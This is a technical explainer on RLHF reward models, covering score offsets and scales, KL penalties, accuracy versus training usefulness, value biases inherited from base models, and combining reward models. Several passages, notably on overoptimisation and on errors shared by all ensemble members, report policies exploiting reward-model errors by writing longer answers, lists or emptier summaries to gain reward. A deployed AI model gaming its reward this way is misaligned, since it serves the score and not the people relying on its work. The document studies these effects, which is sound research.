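Because the best policy under a KL penalty depends on the scores only through $r/\beta$, a wider score scale has the same effect as a smaller $\beta$. At $\beta = 1$, a gap of one point multiplies the odds between two answers by 2.7. Tripling all the scores widens the gap to three points, which multiplies the odds by 20. If the policy can write only these two answers, and the reference model makes them equally likely, the higher-scoring answer's probability is 73% with the original scores and 95% with the tripled ones. The KL divergence from the reference model grows from 0.11 to 0.50. Raising $\beta$ to 3 would restore the original policy exactly.

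Training a policy with each of two reward models at the same $\beta$ is therefore not a fair test. The reward model with the wider scale moves its policy further from the reference model, which may improve the answers more or give the policy more opportunity to exploit errors. A fairer test is to try several values of $\beta$ for each reward model and compare policies at the same distance from the reference model. GRPO in its usual form avoids the problem because it standardises the rewards, but with PPO developers have to standardise them themselves.

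Since a bias repair can also change the score scale, Lamparth and colleagues define a version of their correction that doesn't depend on it.

### What accuracy can compare

Reward models whose scores have different offsets and scales can still be compared by how they order answers to the same prompt, how many pairs they get right, and the quality of the answers they choose in best-of-N. Pairwise accuracy has become the common measure because it works for every kind of output, even for models that only pick the better of two answers.

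Wang and colleagues used it to compare several kinds of reward model with the same base model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, and annotations of the same answers:

| Reward model | RewardBench accuracy |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness rating | 93.0% |
| Bradley-Terry, ordinary loss | 91.5% |
| Bradley-Terry, scaled loss | 92.7% |
| Helpfulness rating first, then Bradley-Terry with scaled loss | 93.7% |
| Written comparison of the two answers | 88.1% |

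Each figure has a standard error of about half a point, so the differences between the first four are small. The written comparisons did clearly worse. Training a model to output only the label of the better answer, without written reasons, raised accuracy from 88.1% to 90.0%.

The fourth model's second stage uses Bradley-Terry training, which doesn't keep scores on the fixed 0 to 4 rating scale and leaves the prompt offset free again. NVIDIA combined the two kinds of training to build its Nemotron reward model, and this is consistent with NVIDIA's warning against comparing scores across prompts.

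Zhou and Li made a similar comparison between two eight-billion-parameter models from the Tulu 3 series. The dedicated reward model got 62.7% of pairs right, and the DPO-trained model got 55.4%. Comparing the models' scores directly would not reveal this difference, because one model outputs Bradley-Terry points and the other outputs log ratios.

However, accuracies are comparable only when measured on the same pairs. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) built a test in which a single language model wrote both the correct and the incorrect answer to each question. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B got 56% of these pairs right and Nemotron-4-340B-Reward got 61%. On RewardBench the order was reversed, with 93.8% for Skywork and 92.0% for Nemotron. Answers from the same model are more alike, which makes the pairs harder to judge and more like the choices a reward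 model faces in training.

Pairwise accuracy doesn't fully determine best-of-N results either. Zhou and Li gave each reward model a prompt and four answers in different styles, only one of which suited the prompt. The best 8-billion-parameter reward model, from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, got 70.0% of pairs right but chose the correct answer out of four only 49.2% of the time, because it had to score that answer above all three others. Two of the scoring methods for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct differed by about three percentage points on pairs (61.3% and 58.2%) but were almost equal when choosing from four (37.2% and 36.8%).

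Researchers sometimes need to pool scores from many prompts. Frick and colleagues wanted to know how well a score separates correct from incorrect answers overall, so they first rescaled the scores for each prompt to run from 0 to 1. Scores of 1, 2 and 3 become 0, 0.5 and 1, and so do scores of 101, 102 and 103. This removes both the offset and the scale, but it also discards useful information. If the scores for one prompt differ by only 0.01, its best and worst answers end up as far apart as those for any other prompt.

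### When an accurate reward model trains slowly

Most reward models are meant for training a policy, and accuracy is an imperfect guide to how well they do it. Frick and colleagues trained language models with different reward models and had people compare the results on Chatbot Arena. Among the top reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce worse language models. In Wen and colleagues' experiment with ten reward models, the correlation was positive. Both findings may be right, since a benchmark can separate good reward models from bad ones without ranking the best correctly.

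*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) offers one explanation of why accuracy is not enough. A reward model can put every pair of answers in the right order but score them so close together that training does little to change the policy.

Take a policy that can write only two answers and gives the better one a probability $p = \sigma(\theta)$, where $\theta$ is the parameter that training adjusts. Ignoring the KL penalty, the average reward changes with $\theta$ at the rate

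$$p(1-p)\,\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big).$$

At $p = 0.5$, a gap of 2 points gives a rate of 0.5, while a gap of 0.2 gives 0.05. Both reward models are perfectly accurate, but at the same learning rate, the policy initially learns ten times more slowly from the one with the smaller gap.

For policies with many possible answers, Razin and colleagues use the reward variance, the variance of the scores over the answers the policy is likely to write to a prompt. They prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount grows at least in proportion to the inverse cube root of this variance. A variance 1,000 times smaller makes this minimum time 10 times longer, and the real slowdown can be much greater. The proof assumes very small training steps and exact gradients, whereas real training estimates its gradients from samples.

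Doubling all scores multiplies the variance by four, so the researchers put all their reward models on the same scale before comparing them. The variance can still differ because reward models place their large score gaps between different answers. Suppose a reward model gives 0 to a terrible answer, 9.9 to a good one and 10 to an excellent one. If the policy writes only good and excellent answers, their scores differ by at most 0.1, although the model's scores span 10 points.

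In the main experiment, the policy was Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model. ArmoRM served as the true reward, so the researchers could measure real improvement without asking people. They trained five reward models on labels from ArmoRM, varying the share of pairs that contained the policy's own answers. They made a sixth by compressing ArmoRM's scores without changing their order.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on other models' answers |
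|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Compressed ArmoRM | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

They used RLOO to train a policy with each of these. RLOO is an algorithm that compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the other answers to the same prompt. The compressed version of ArmoRM raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. In the first couple of epochs, training with one of the imperfect reward models worked better than training with ArmoRM directly. This advantage didn't last, because with imperfect reward models the true reward levelled off sooner and could start to fall as the policy exploited their errors.

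After one epoch, the increase in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. These figures come from very few reward models, and the negative correlation depends heavily on the compressed model, which the researchers built to be accurate and slow. Among the five ordinary reward models, variance and accuracy on the policy's answers rose together, so we can't tell from those five which helped more.

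The choice of algorithm probably matters too. GRPO standardises rewards, which enlarges small differences and should help a policy learn from compressed scores. Razin and colleagues tested GRPO in a second experiment with public reward models, but not with the compressed one. They also prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for best-of-N, however close together its scores are.

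The second experiment used four public reward models and several starting policies from the Pythia and Llama 3.2 families. RM-Gemma-2B had the lowest RewardBench score, 65.4, but the highest reward variance with every policy. Policies trained with it gained the most reward by its own measure, but not the highest true reward, because its scores were too often wrong. The most accurate reward model didn't always produce the highest true reward either, and which one did depended on the starting policy. A developer choosing a reward model therefore needs to test it on answers from their own policy, and check both how far apart it scores those answers and how often it orders them correctly.

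## The same preference data on different base models

A developer who knows that raw scores from unrelated reward models can't be compared might still compare scores within one model family. But reward models in the same "family" may share either a base model line, such as Llama 3.1, or a training recipe, meaning the same preference data, loss and settings. A few share both and differ only in size.

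The three Skywork-Reward-V2 models in *One Bias After Another* share a training recipe but have different base models. On RewardBench 2, their average scores for correct answers were 4.2, 9.0 and 18.1, and their average gaps between correct and incorrect answers were 3.7, 10.7 and 20.2 points, respectively. Accuracy ranged only from 70% to 89%, so differences in accuracy can hardly explain why the largest gap was more than five times the smallest. The models have different score scales, and a score of 5 is above the average for correct answers in the first model but far below it in the third.

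The choice of base model can change which of two answers scores higher, as well as the zero point and scale of the scores. A developer could correct differences in zero point and scale by shifting and stretching each model's scores, but this never changes which answer a model scores higher.

### "Love" and "Freedom"

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) builds on exhaustive token search, a method that Christian and four co-authors published in 2025. In this method, a reward model scores every token in its vocabulary as the reply to a question that calls for a one-word answer. This produces a complete ranking, so researchers don't have to guess which answers to test.

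In the 2025 paper, two reward models scored answers to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The same developer had trained both on the same preference data, but one was built on Google's Gemma and the other on Meta's Llama. The Gemma model gave its highest scores to variants of "Love", and the Llama model to variants of "Freedom". Suppose the Gemma model scores "Love" 4 and "Freedom" 2, while the Llama model scores them 1 and 3. Adding a constant to the Llama model's scores, or multiplying them by a positive number, still leaves "Freedom" ahead.

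The pair belonged to a study of ten leading reward models from RewardBench, four based on Gemma and six on Llama. Across the 45 possible pairs, the choice of base model explained 27% of the variance in how much the models' token rankings differed. Most of the variance therefore came from other factors, such as the training data or the loss. Model size may also have contributed to the 27%, because three of the four Gemma models have 27 billion parameters and none of the Llama models has more than eight billion.

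Christian and colleagues then tested the same ten models with 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst. They took words for agency (individual goals, such as "success" and "freedom") and communion (relationships, such as "love" and "friends") from a dictionary compiled by psychologists. When the question was about the best thing, the Llama models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than the Gemma models did. The pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing. The differences were medium-sized, from 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations.

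Both the Llama and Gemma models had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens, but the difference was smaller for Llama. The Llama models averaged 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words, while the Gemma models had five communion words and no agency words.

### The difference before preference training

The same pattern appears in the language models that developers turn into these reward models. Christian and colleagues compared the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B gave to 82 agency and communion nouns as answers. Llama ranked the agency nouns higher and Gemma the communion nouns, in both the instruction-tuned and pretrained-only versions.

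They also treated the difference between the two models as a reward. The log ratio that serves as DPO's implicit reward also works for two models that nobody derived from each other, and here it gives the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama. In practice, the log ratio is largest for junk tokens that neither model would ever write. The researchers therefore weighted it by the average of the two probabilities:

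$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p + q)\,(\log q - \log p),$$

where $p$ is Gemma's probability for a token and $q$ is Llama's. If $p$ is 0.1 and $q$ is 0.5, the weighted value is 0.48. A junk token with probabilities of $10^{-12}$ and $10^{-8}$ has a much larger log ratio, 9.2 compared with 1.6, but its weighted value is practically zero.

"Freedom" had the highest value of the 85,517 tokens that both vocabularies contain. "Love" had the second lowest, above only a Markdown symbol for bold text. "Freedom" also had a higher value than "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama 3 model with a Gemma 2 model. The models ranged from one billion to 70 billion parameters, and the gap tended to grow with model size.

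Reward models can inherit such differences because preference pairs cover very few of the answers a model may have to score. The model scores the rest using features of the text that it already represents, most of which come from pretraining. If no training pair compares "Love" with "Freedom", the preference data may do little to change their order inherited from the base model.

### Training matched reward models

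Public reward models differ in many ways at once, so Christian and colleagues trained their own. They trained the instruction-following versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B with the Bradley-Terry loss, using identical settings and two passes through the data. The two datasets were Skywork's collection of about 77,000 preference pairs and Unified Feedback, from which they took subsets of 13,000 to 106,000 pairs. They saved each model every 1,000 steps and repeated the token search.

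With the Skywork data, the gap between the two models was widest at the first checkpoint. It narrowed until about step 4,000 as the Gemma model raised its scores for agency words and the Llama model raised its scores for communion words. After that the rankings settled, and the gap remained until training ended at step 9,578. Training longer on the same pairs would probably not have closed the gap.

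The amount of data mattered, while its source made little difference. Christian and colleagues estimate that reducing the difference between Gemma and Llama took about 100,000 pairs or more. In another experiment, a reward model built on Qwen2.5-3B favoured communion words even more than the Gemma model did, and the gap between it and the other two remained even with the largest subset. Two public reward models from the GRM series, one built on Gemma and one on Llama, still differed strikingly after training on more than 630,000 pairs. GRM training adds a term to the loss that preserves the base model's ability to write text, which may also preserve its preferences.

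These runs are the best evidence that the base model causes the difference, since nothing else varied between the matched models. But the difference may not last as long as they suggest. Christian and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights (LoRA), and in Kim and colleagues' work on length bias, full retraining changed a reward model's choices where LoRA had no effect. The runs also used fixed random seeds, so they don't show how much two reward models on the same base would differ by chance.

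Asking for the greatest thing ever in one word is also an unusual test, because there is no correct reply and few preference datasets contain anything similar. The 2025 paper found the same qualitative pattern when it searched for high-scoring answers of several tokens. Even so, two reward models that rank "Love" differently can still rank a correct program and a buggy one in the same order.

### One pretrained model, several reward models

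Base models also affect scores on tasks with correct answers. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) trained 120 reward models to study what determines performance on its benchmark. The table shows the best reward model from each starting model, all trained on the same combination of two datasets, one from Skywork and one from Tulu 3, a series of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Except in the last column, the figures are percentages of prompts on which the reward model picked the correct answer out of four, so guessing would give 25%.

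| Starting point | Mathematics | Safety | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, pretraining only | 61.2 | 82.7 | 54.1 |
| Tulu 3 8B, trained to imitate examples | 57.9 | 89.8 | 60.6 |
| Tulu 3 8B, after DPO | 62.8 | 86.0 | 64.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 61.7 | 89.6 | 76.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 71.6 | 79.8 | 87.6 |

The Qwen reward model was the best at mathematics and the worst at safety. On mathematics, it even beat Llama-based reward models with 70 billion parameters. Malik and colleagues point out that Qwen's own instruction-following models are also strong at mathematics.

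The first four starting points all derive from Llama 3.1 8B, yet their reward models differ by up to 7 points on safety and 22 on ties. A reward model's performance therefore depends partly on the later training that turned the pretrained model into an assistant.

The ties column is the most relevant to comparing scores. Its prompts have several equally good answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model does well if every correct answer scores higher than every incorrect one, and if the gap between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones. Two reward models can rank answers in the same order but differ in which score differences are large. Suppose one model scores "red" 5, "green" 4 and "brown" 1, while another scores them 5, 2 and 1. The first has a gap of 3 between "green" and "brown" and a spread of 1 between the correct answers, while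 the second has a gap of 1 and a spread of 3. Adding a constant or changing the scale can't make the two sets of scores match.

### A preference for certain models' answers

A reward model may also favour the kind of text that its own base model writes. Malik and colleagues had reward models score answers from eight language models to 977 prompts. They converted the scores to ranks within each prompt because they did not consider raw scores from different reward models meaningfully comparable. Reward models built on Llama, Qwen or Tulu ranked answers from their own model family slightly higher than other reward models did. The effect remained when the researchers separated the reward models by training data.

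*One Bias After Another* measures style more finely. For each answer, the researchers calculated its average log probability per byte of text under a language model $m$, then subtracted the median of the same quantity under nine other language models:

$$\Delta s_m(x, y) = s_m(y \mid x) - \operatorname{median}_{k \neq m}\, s_k(y \mid x).$$

A positive value means the answer is more typical of model $m$ than of the others. If $m$ averages −0.5 per byte and the median of the others is −0.7, the value is 0.2. The researchers computed this value for ten language models and 4,800 answers, and correlated it with the scores of the five reward models from their padding tests.

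The correlations were weak, with a mean absolute value between 0.08 and 0.12 for each reward model, but for individual language models they reached absolute values of 0.2 to 0.4. The table shows five of the ten language models.

| Reward model | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 2 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 0.27 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.01 | −0.12 |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.19 | −0.21 | 0.05 |
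| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.17 | −0.12 | −0.01 |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.10 | −0.12 | −0.05 |
| DeBERTa | 0.18 | 0.13 | −0.01 | 0.16 | −0.23 |

All five reward models had their highest correlation with Qwen2.5 7B, which is not the base of any of them, so resemblance to their own base models doesn't explain these numbers. The Skywork model built on Qwen3 8B had a correlation of only 0.06 with its own base and 0.17 with Llama 3.1 8B.

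The recipe seems to matter more than the base model here. Across all ten language models, the Skywork Llama model's correlations differ by 0.05 on average from those of the Skywork Qwen 8B model, which shares its recipe, and by 0.09 from those of the AllenAI model, which shares its base. One comparison can't establish a rule, but it suggests that reward models may get some preferences from the base model and others from the preference data.

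Part of the correlation may reflect quality rather than style. Answers to which Qwen2.5 7B assigns high probability may be better, and the same reward models had negative correlations with the much weaker Qwen2.5 0.5B. The researchers also pooled answers to 2,400 prompts, so prompt offsets can influence the result. Even at face value, a correlation of 0.1 corresponds to about 1% of the variance in score ranks, and one of 0.4 to 16%. The effect on most scores is small, but a policy could exploit it during training.

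### A reward model from outside the policy's line

Malik and colleagues found a more serious consequence of the base model when they used their reward models for PPO. The policy was always the Tulu 3 8B model trained to imitate examples, and the prompts came from Tulu's preference data. Before PPO, the policy averaged 54.1 points on nine tasks. The table compares reward models trained with the same learning rate for one pass through the data. Cells with two numbers show results for two such reward models. The best-of-16 column also uses answers from the Tulu policy, but on a different set of tasks, so its figures can't be compared with those after PPO.

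| Reward model's starting point | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | Tulu | 60.0, 59.1 | 53.6, 53.0 | 59.5, 60.3 |
| Llama Instruct | Tulu | 69.4 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
| Tulu | Skywork | 65.6 | 49.2 | 58.5 |
| Tulu | Both | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Llama Instruct | Both | 72.9, 71.9 | 56.4, 55.7 | 54.5, 55.8 |

The first two rows use the same preference data and differ only in the base model. Replacing Tulu with Llama Instruct raised the benchmark score by more than nine points but lowered the result after PPO by three to four. With both datasets, the result after PPO fell by five to six points. The reward model with the highest benchmark score improved the policy by only 0.4 points, hardly more than the 0.1 points from a deliberately bad reward model that did worse than guessing on the benchmark.

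Unfamiliar prompts have a separate and apparently smaller effect. A Tulu reward model trained only on Skywork's data had not seen the kind of prompts that PPO used, and the policy trained with it scored 58.5, one to two points lower than with Tulu's data. A similar reward model trained for two passes produced a policy that scored 57.0. The gap disappeared when the reward model was trained on both datasets. Skywork's pairs also differ from Tulu's in their answers and labels, so the prompts may not be the only cause.

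The Llama Instruct reward models ranked the Tulu policy's answers well, since they had the best results in best-of-16. The problem with PPO must therefore have involved the spacing of their scores or the answers that the policy began to write during training. Malik and colleagues used a KL penalty coefficient of $\beta = 0.05$ and found that the problem persisted at 0.0325. These values differ by a factor of only 1.5, while the Skywork models' score gaps differed by a factor of more than five, so a mismatch in score scale could still explain the problem. *One Bias After Another* suggests that sensitivity to style may also contribute.

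Tulu and Llama Instruct both derive from Llama 3.1 8B, so the reward model and the policy can share a pretrained base and still be a poor match. Malik and colleagues tested only one policy and only reward models with the same tokenizer, which left out Qwen and Gemma. They advise applying the recipe of a top-ranked reward model to one's own model rather than using the published reward model directly.

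### Different sizes, one source of labels

The best case for comparison within a family comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They wanted to know how far they could optimize a policy against a reward model's score before its answers got worse. Human labels would have been too expensive, so they treated the scores of a "gold" reward model with six billion parameters as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. They then trained "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels.

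The proxies shared an architecture (GPT-3), a recipe and a source of labels. Gao and colleagues still didn't compare their raw scores. They made two adjustments first:

- They subtracted a constant from each reward model's scores so that the starting policy's answers averaged zero.
- They multiplied each proxy's scores by a constant so that its predicted preferences matched the gold model's confidence as well as possible on held-out pairs.

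The second adjustment was necessary because the labels recorded only which answer won. If the gold model scores one answer a point higher than another, it predicts a 73% preference, but the label is the same as for a gap of ten points. A proxy might learn a gap of 4 and predict 98%. Multiplying its scores by 0.25 restores the 73%. The researchers made both adjustments after the experiments. They note that adjusting the scores afterwards can't affect best-of-N and probably had no effect on PPO, because they ran it without a KL penalty in most experiments and with an optimiser insensitive to the scale of the loss.

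Subtracting one constant per model leaves the prompt offsets in place. Suppose the starting policy's answers average 2 on prompt A and −8 on prompt B. Subtracting the overall average of −3 gives 5 and −5, so an ordinary answer to A still scores 10 points more than an ordinary answer to B. This didn't affect Gao and colleagues' comparison, because they averaged scores over the same distribution of prompts before and after optimisation, so the offsets cancelled. The adjusted scores can be used to compare average gains, but not single answers to different prompts.

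As optimisation continued, the proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N} = d\,(\alpha - \beta' d), \qquad R_{\text{PPO}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta' \log d),$$

where $\alpha$ describes the early gain and $\beta'$ the later loss (it is unrelated to the weight of the KL penalty). For best-of-N with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta' = 0.2$, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when $d = 2.5$. If $\beta'$ is 0.1, it peaks at 2.5 when $d = 5$. The real coefficients changed smoothly with the proxy's size, and larger proxies had a smaller $\beta'$. The researchers chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

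These regular curves support the family rule less strongly than they appear to, because they show gold scores. The same gold reward model scored every policy, so the curves don't depend on whether a point from a small proxy equals a point from a large one. Curves of the proxies' own scores would depend on that, and Gao and colleagues couldn't find a formula that fitted those scores well, even after both adjustments.

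The adjustments also rely on the starting policy's answers. Once training has changed the policy, two proxies can give the same adjusted score while the gold scores differ, because the smaller proxy usually has more mistakes for the policy to exploit. Length bias is one such mistake. In other experiments, Gao and colleagues had seen optimised policies write very long answers even when a short one would have been better.

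Even proxies trained with the same recipe didn't always produce usable scores. Gao and colleagues excluded two proxies with fewer than 3 million parameters because their accuracy was near chance. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size learned very little. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data but did not identify an explicit law for its effect. The gold model came from the same model family as the proxies, so the experiment largely avoided the disagreements between base models that Christian and colleagues later found. Gao and colleagues warn that correlation between reward models may limit how far their results apply to human labels.

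### When scores within a family are comparable

Raw scores are strictly comparable only if they come from the same reward model and are for answers to the same prompt. Reward models trained with the same recipe can score on different scales, as the Skywork models do, and models built on the same base can learn different preferences. Models that share a recipe, a base and preference labels are the most promising to compare, but their scores still need a common zero and a common scale, and evidence that both hold for the answers being compared.

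A developer could establish these in three steps:

1. Collect several answers to each prompt from one reference policy, and subtract their average score under each reward model. Zero then means "as good as this policy's usual answer to this prompt", and the prompt offset is gone.
2. Have several people judge each of a set of held-out pairs, and multiply each reward model's scores by the constant that best fits the observed percentages.
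3. Check on new answers that the adjusted scores agree, separately for each kind of prompt and also for answers from trained policies.

Suppose the reference answers to a prompt average 3 under one reward model and −7 under another, and a new answer scores 5 under the first and 3 under the second. Subtracting each model's reference average gives 2 and 10. If the multipliers are 0.5 and 0.1, the adjusted score is 1 under both models, which corresponds to a predicted 73% chance that the new answer is preferred to one with an adjusted score of zero.

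The third step can fail even when the first two succeed. If one model needs a multiplier of 0.5 for mathematics and 0.2 for advice, no single multiplier will put its scores on the other model's scale. If the two models rank the answers differently, as with "Love" and "Freedom", no choice of zero and multiplier will make their scores agree. The adjusted scores also measure only improvement over the reference policy's usual answer. A score of 1 means the same improvement on an easy question as on a hard one, but the answer to the hard question may still be wrong.

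## Combining the scores of several reward models

Developers sometimes combine the scores of several reward models into one. If the models make different mistakes, the combined score should be harder for a policy to exploit than any single score. Developers may also want a policy to have several qualities, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and use a separate reward model for each. In both cases, the scores may have different zero points and scales.

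### How an offset changes the minimum

A cautious developer might give each answer the lowest score it gets from any reward model, so that an answer does well only if every model rates it highly. The table shows three reward models' scores for two answers to one prompt. In the last two columns, model 3's scores are 10 points higher.

| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer A, model 3 shifted | Answer B, model 3 shifted |
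|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Model 2 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Model 3 | −3 | −2 | 7 | 8 |
| Minimum | −3 | −2 | 1 | 0 |
| Median | 1 | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| Mean | 1.0 | 1.3 | 4.3 | 4.7 |
| Mean minus standard deviation | −2.3 | −2.1 | 1.8 | 1.3 |

The minimum selects B before the shift and A after it, although no model's ranking of the two has changed. The median switches from A to B. On this prompt, the minimum matches the ranking of the model with the lowest offset, which is model 3 before the shift and model 1 after it. The median matches the ranking of the model with the middle offset.

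The mean selects B both times, because the shift raises both averages equally. But the mean is sensitive to the scale of each model's scores. If model 1 scored the answers 10 and 0 instead of 1 and 0, the mean would select A, even though the other two models score B higher.

Subtracting the standard deviation is meant to penalise answers on which the models disagree, but it also penalises differences between the models' offsets. In *DARC*, Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026) use a related penalty and point out that adding the same number to all of an answer's scores doesn't change the penalty. This helps when the scores come from one reward model and share its offset, but not when they come from several models with different offsets.

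### Pulling each pair towards zero

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, note that free prompt offsets make the minimum and the median meaningless. Their remedy is an extra term in the Bradley-Terry loss:

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big) + \eta\,\big(r(x, y_c) + r(x, y_r)\big)^2, \qquad \eta = 0.01.$$

(The paper prints the term with a plus sign in an objective to be maximised, which would push the sums away from zero, so the sign is presumably a misprint.)

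The new term adds 416 to the loss for scores of 103 and 101, but nothing for scores of 1 and −1, which predict the same 88% preference. The first part of the loss doesn't depend on the offset, so it doesn't counteract the new term as that term moves the offset towards zero, and a small $\eta$ can be enough. The new term depends only on the sum of the two scores, so it doesn't set the size of the gap between them.

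If all three models in the example had learned to centre their scores for this pair on zero, model 1 would give A and B scores of 0.5 and −0.5, and the other two would give −0.5 and 0.5. The median would select B, which two of the three models prefer, and the minimum scores would tie at −0.5.

A score of zero now means "halfway between the two answers in a typical training pair for this prompt". Reward models trained on the same pairs share this zero, at least approximately, but the quality it represents varies by prompt. Two excellent answers to one prompt average zero, and so do two poor answers to another. For a new prompt, each reward model also has to predict the midpoint, and their predictions may differ.

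*On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (Hong, Lee et al., 2025) uses a looser version that pulls the average score of a whole training batch towards zero. A pair that averages 10 and another that averages −10 cancel out if they fall in the same batch, so the method has much less control over the offset of each prompt. It is meant to prevent extreme scores. In one experiment, a policy trained with such a reward model wrote answers 40% shorter than a policy trained with an ordinary reward model, and its AlpacaEval win rate was 7% higher. Better offsets can't be the direct cause, because the training algorithm, RLOO, already cancels each prompt's offset.

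### Five pretraining runs and 25 reward models

To find out how much reward models differ by chance, Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained the T5 language model from scratch five times at each of three sizes, up to three billion parameters. The five runs differed only in the random seed, which determined the initial weights and the sample of pretraining text. For each task, they then trained five reward models from each pretrained model, again with different seeds, giving 25 reward models per size and task.

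The 25 largest reward models were about equally accurate on held-out pairs of Reddit summaries, averaging 71.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when they scored 64 sampled summaries for each prompt, two reward models with the same pretraining ranked the same summary first for 43% of prompts, and two with different pretraining for only 26%. Changing the pretraining seed is therefore enough to change which summary ranks first, even without the larger differences between base models such as Gemma and Llama.

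The researchers combined reward models in groups of five, in which the models either shared the same pretraining or were each pretrained differently. Each group chose one of 64 summaries or one of 32 answers in a conversation with an assistant. The table shows how often a larger T5 reward model scored the chosen summary or answer higher than one from the starting policy.

| Combination | Summaries, same pretraining | Summaries, different pretraining | Conversations, same pretraining | Conversations, different pretraining |
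|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 87.3% | 90.0% | 80.5% | 81.6% |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 87.2% | 89.5% | 78.8% | 79.7% |
| Median | 86.7% | 88.9% | 79.0% | 79.8% |
| Minimum | 86.8% | 88.3% | 78.8% | 79.2% |

A single reward model averaged 85.3% on summaries and 77.9% on conversations. Every combination scored higher, and combining models with different pretraining raised scores more. The judge had been trained on the same preference data as the combined models, so it could share their errors. The researchers therefore also used PaLM 2 as a judge, a general language model that had not seen this data. In its judgments, combinations again did better than single models, but different pretraining had a significant advantage only on summaries.

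The mean did best in all four columns. Prompt offsets can't change which answer has the highest mean, so the table is no evidence that fixing the offsets improved the choices. The more cautious combinations did slightly better only with smaller reward models on summaries. With the smallest models, subtracting the standard deviation raised the win rate from 72.1% to 73.1%.

Combining reward models also reduced the decline in summary quality when the KL penalty in PPO was weakened from 0.1 to 0.01. With a single small reward model, the judge's average score for summaries fell from −0.40 to −1.78. With the median score from five reward models with different pretraining, it fell from −0.35 to −0.87.

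### Errors that all members share

Combining scores can't remove an error that every reward model makes. Suppose five reward models each score an answer half a point higher when it is padded. The mean, median and minimum all rise by half a point and the standard deviation stays the same, so none of the four can be used to detect the length bias.

Eisenstein and colleagues found such errors in all three of their tasks, even with five different pretraining runs:

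- Policies trained to be helpful began to write lists. About 8% of the answers in the preference data had this format, but the share rose to roughly 50% for the group and for three of its five members.
- Reddit summaries became twice as long and copied longer passages from the post.
- News summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter and contained fewer numbers.

The last reward came from a model that checks whether a summary follows from its source, rather than from a model trained on preference pairs. A summary that makes fewer claims has fewer chances to be wrong, so writing less was the easy way to gain reward. The direction of the length change depended on what the reward measured, and it was the same for all five reward models.

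The researchers attribute this to reward models trained on the same data extrapolating in the same way. Combining the models helps with close decisions, where they disagree. But they can all be confidently wrong about answers far from any training pair, and reinforcement learning moves the policy towards such answers.

### Scoring against a reference answer

Four of the same researchers also worked on combining reward models for different qualities. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, replace each score with

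$$u(x, y) = \log \sigma\big(r(x, y) - r(x, y_{\text{ref}})\big),$$

where $y_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference answer to the same prompt. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the sigmoid gives the probability that a judge prefers $y$ to the reference. If "good" means "preferred to the reference", then $u$ is the logarithm of the probability that the answer is good.

If the reward is the logarithm of the probability that an answer is good, the logarithm cancels the exponential in the formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty. At a penalty weight of $\beta = 1$, that policy gives each answer a probability proportional to the starting model's probability for it multiplied by the probability that it is good. Sampling from this policy is equivalent to sampling from the starting model and keeping only the good answers.

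Suppose the reference answer scores 1:

| Answer | Score | Score minus reference | Log sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | −1 | −2 | −2.13 |
| Good | 3 | 2 | −0.13 |
| Excellent | 5 | 4 | −0.02 |

With the original scores at $\beta = 1$, the excellent answer's two-point lead over the good one would multiply its odds relative to the good one by 7.4. The transformation reduces this lead to 0.11, which multiplies the odds by only 1.1. It halves the good answer's lead over the weak one, from 4 to 2. The policy therefore gains most by improving answers that are worse than the reference.

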